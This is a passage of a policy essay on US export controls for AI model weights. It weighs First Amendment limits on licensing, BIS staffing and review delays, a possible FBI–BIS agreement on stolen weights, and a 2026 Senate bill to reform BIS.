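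The closest precedent is an export control case. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the requirement to get a license before publishing the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program. As another Lawfare essay recounts, an appeals court ruled that the code was expressive enough for First Amendment protection even though it also performed a function, noting that people write source code partly for other people to read. But the court then agreed to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a final decision.

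People can't read weights the way they read source code, so the argument that weights are not speech seems stronger. The government would still face legal risk if its rule also covered the scientific paper or the code released with a model.

In October 2026, Vagle proposed building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. This is a sensible precaution, because a court that later decided weights were speech might then have less reason to strike the system down. In film licensing cases, courts have required a quick decision and prompt judicial review, and have put the burden of proof on the government.

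BIS's current system would struggle to meet those requirements, because licensing is slow and ECRA limits judicial review. Congress would have to set a deadline for decisions on publication and give developers a way to challenge them in court. BIS would then need more licensing officers, technical experts and lawyers, since extra agents wouldn't speed up reviews. Researchers have been publishing the weights of more than ten biological models a month, so even a review limited to those could be a lot of work for a small team.

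### Giving the lead to the FBI

The FBI could lead investigations of stolen or smuggled weights, while BIS decided which weights needed a license and provided experts to explain the rules in court. The FBI would probably hear about a theft first, and it has offices in many American embassies. A developer might also be more willing to call the FBI than BIS, because the FBI can't fine it for breaking export rules.

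The FBI and BIS could sign a written agreement on cases involving model weights. It could settle who receives the first report, who preserves the evidence and when the FBI must tell BIS about a possible export violation. No such agreement appears to be public. Making one would not require a new agency and might not require a new law. The FBI and BIS have already investigated export cases jointly, and in 2023 the Justice and Commerce Departments created the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to bring their investigators together.

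The arrangement has disadvantages for cases that involve no theft. A developer that sends its own weights abroad without a license, or a university that gives a foreign student access to them, may have made a mistake that calls for a warning or a civil fine. The FBI can't impose either, and some university officials have found its advice poorly suited to academic work. BIS would therefore have to keep responsibility for these cases. FBI agents also have other priorities, and an export case with no obvious sign of spying could wait a long time.

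BIS would need fewer new agents to enforce controls on weights if the FBI investigated thefts, but it would still need more people who understand AI models. A bill that Senators Kevin Cramer and Andy Kim introduced in June 2026 might help a little, though Congress does not appear to have passed it. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the bill would increase BIS's funding and create technical advisory committees on subjects including chips and AI, whose members would sign nondisclosure agreements and be replaced every three years. Such a committee could help BIS better define which weights are dangerous. BIS would still need its own engineers to examine a suspicious file and testify about it, perhaps years after the committee's members had changed.
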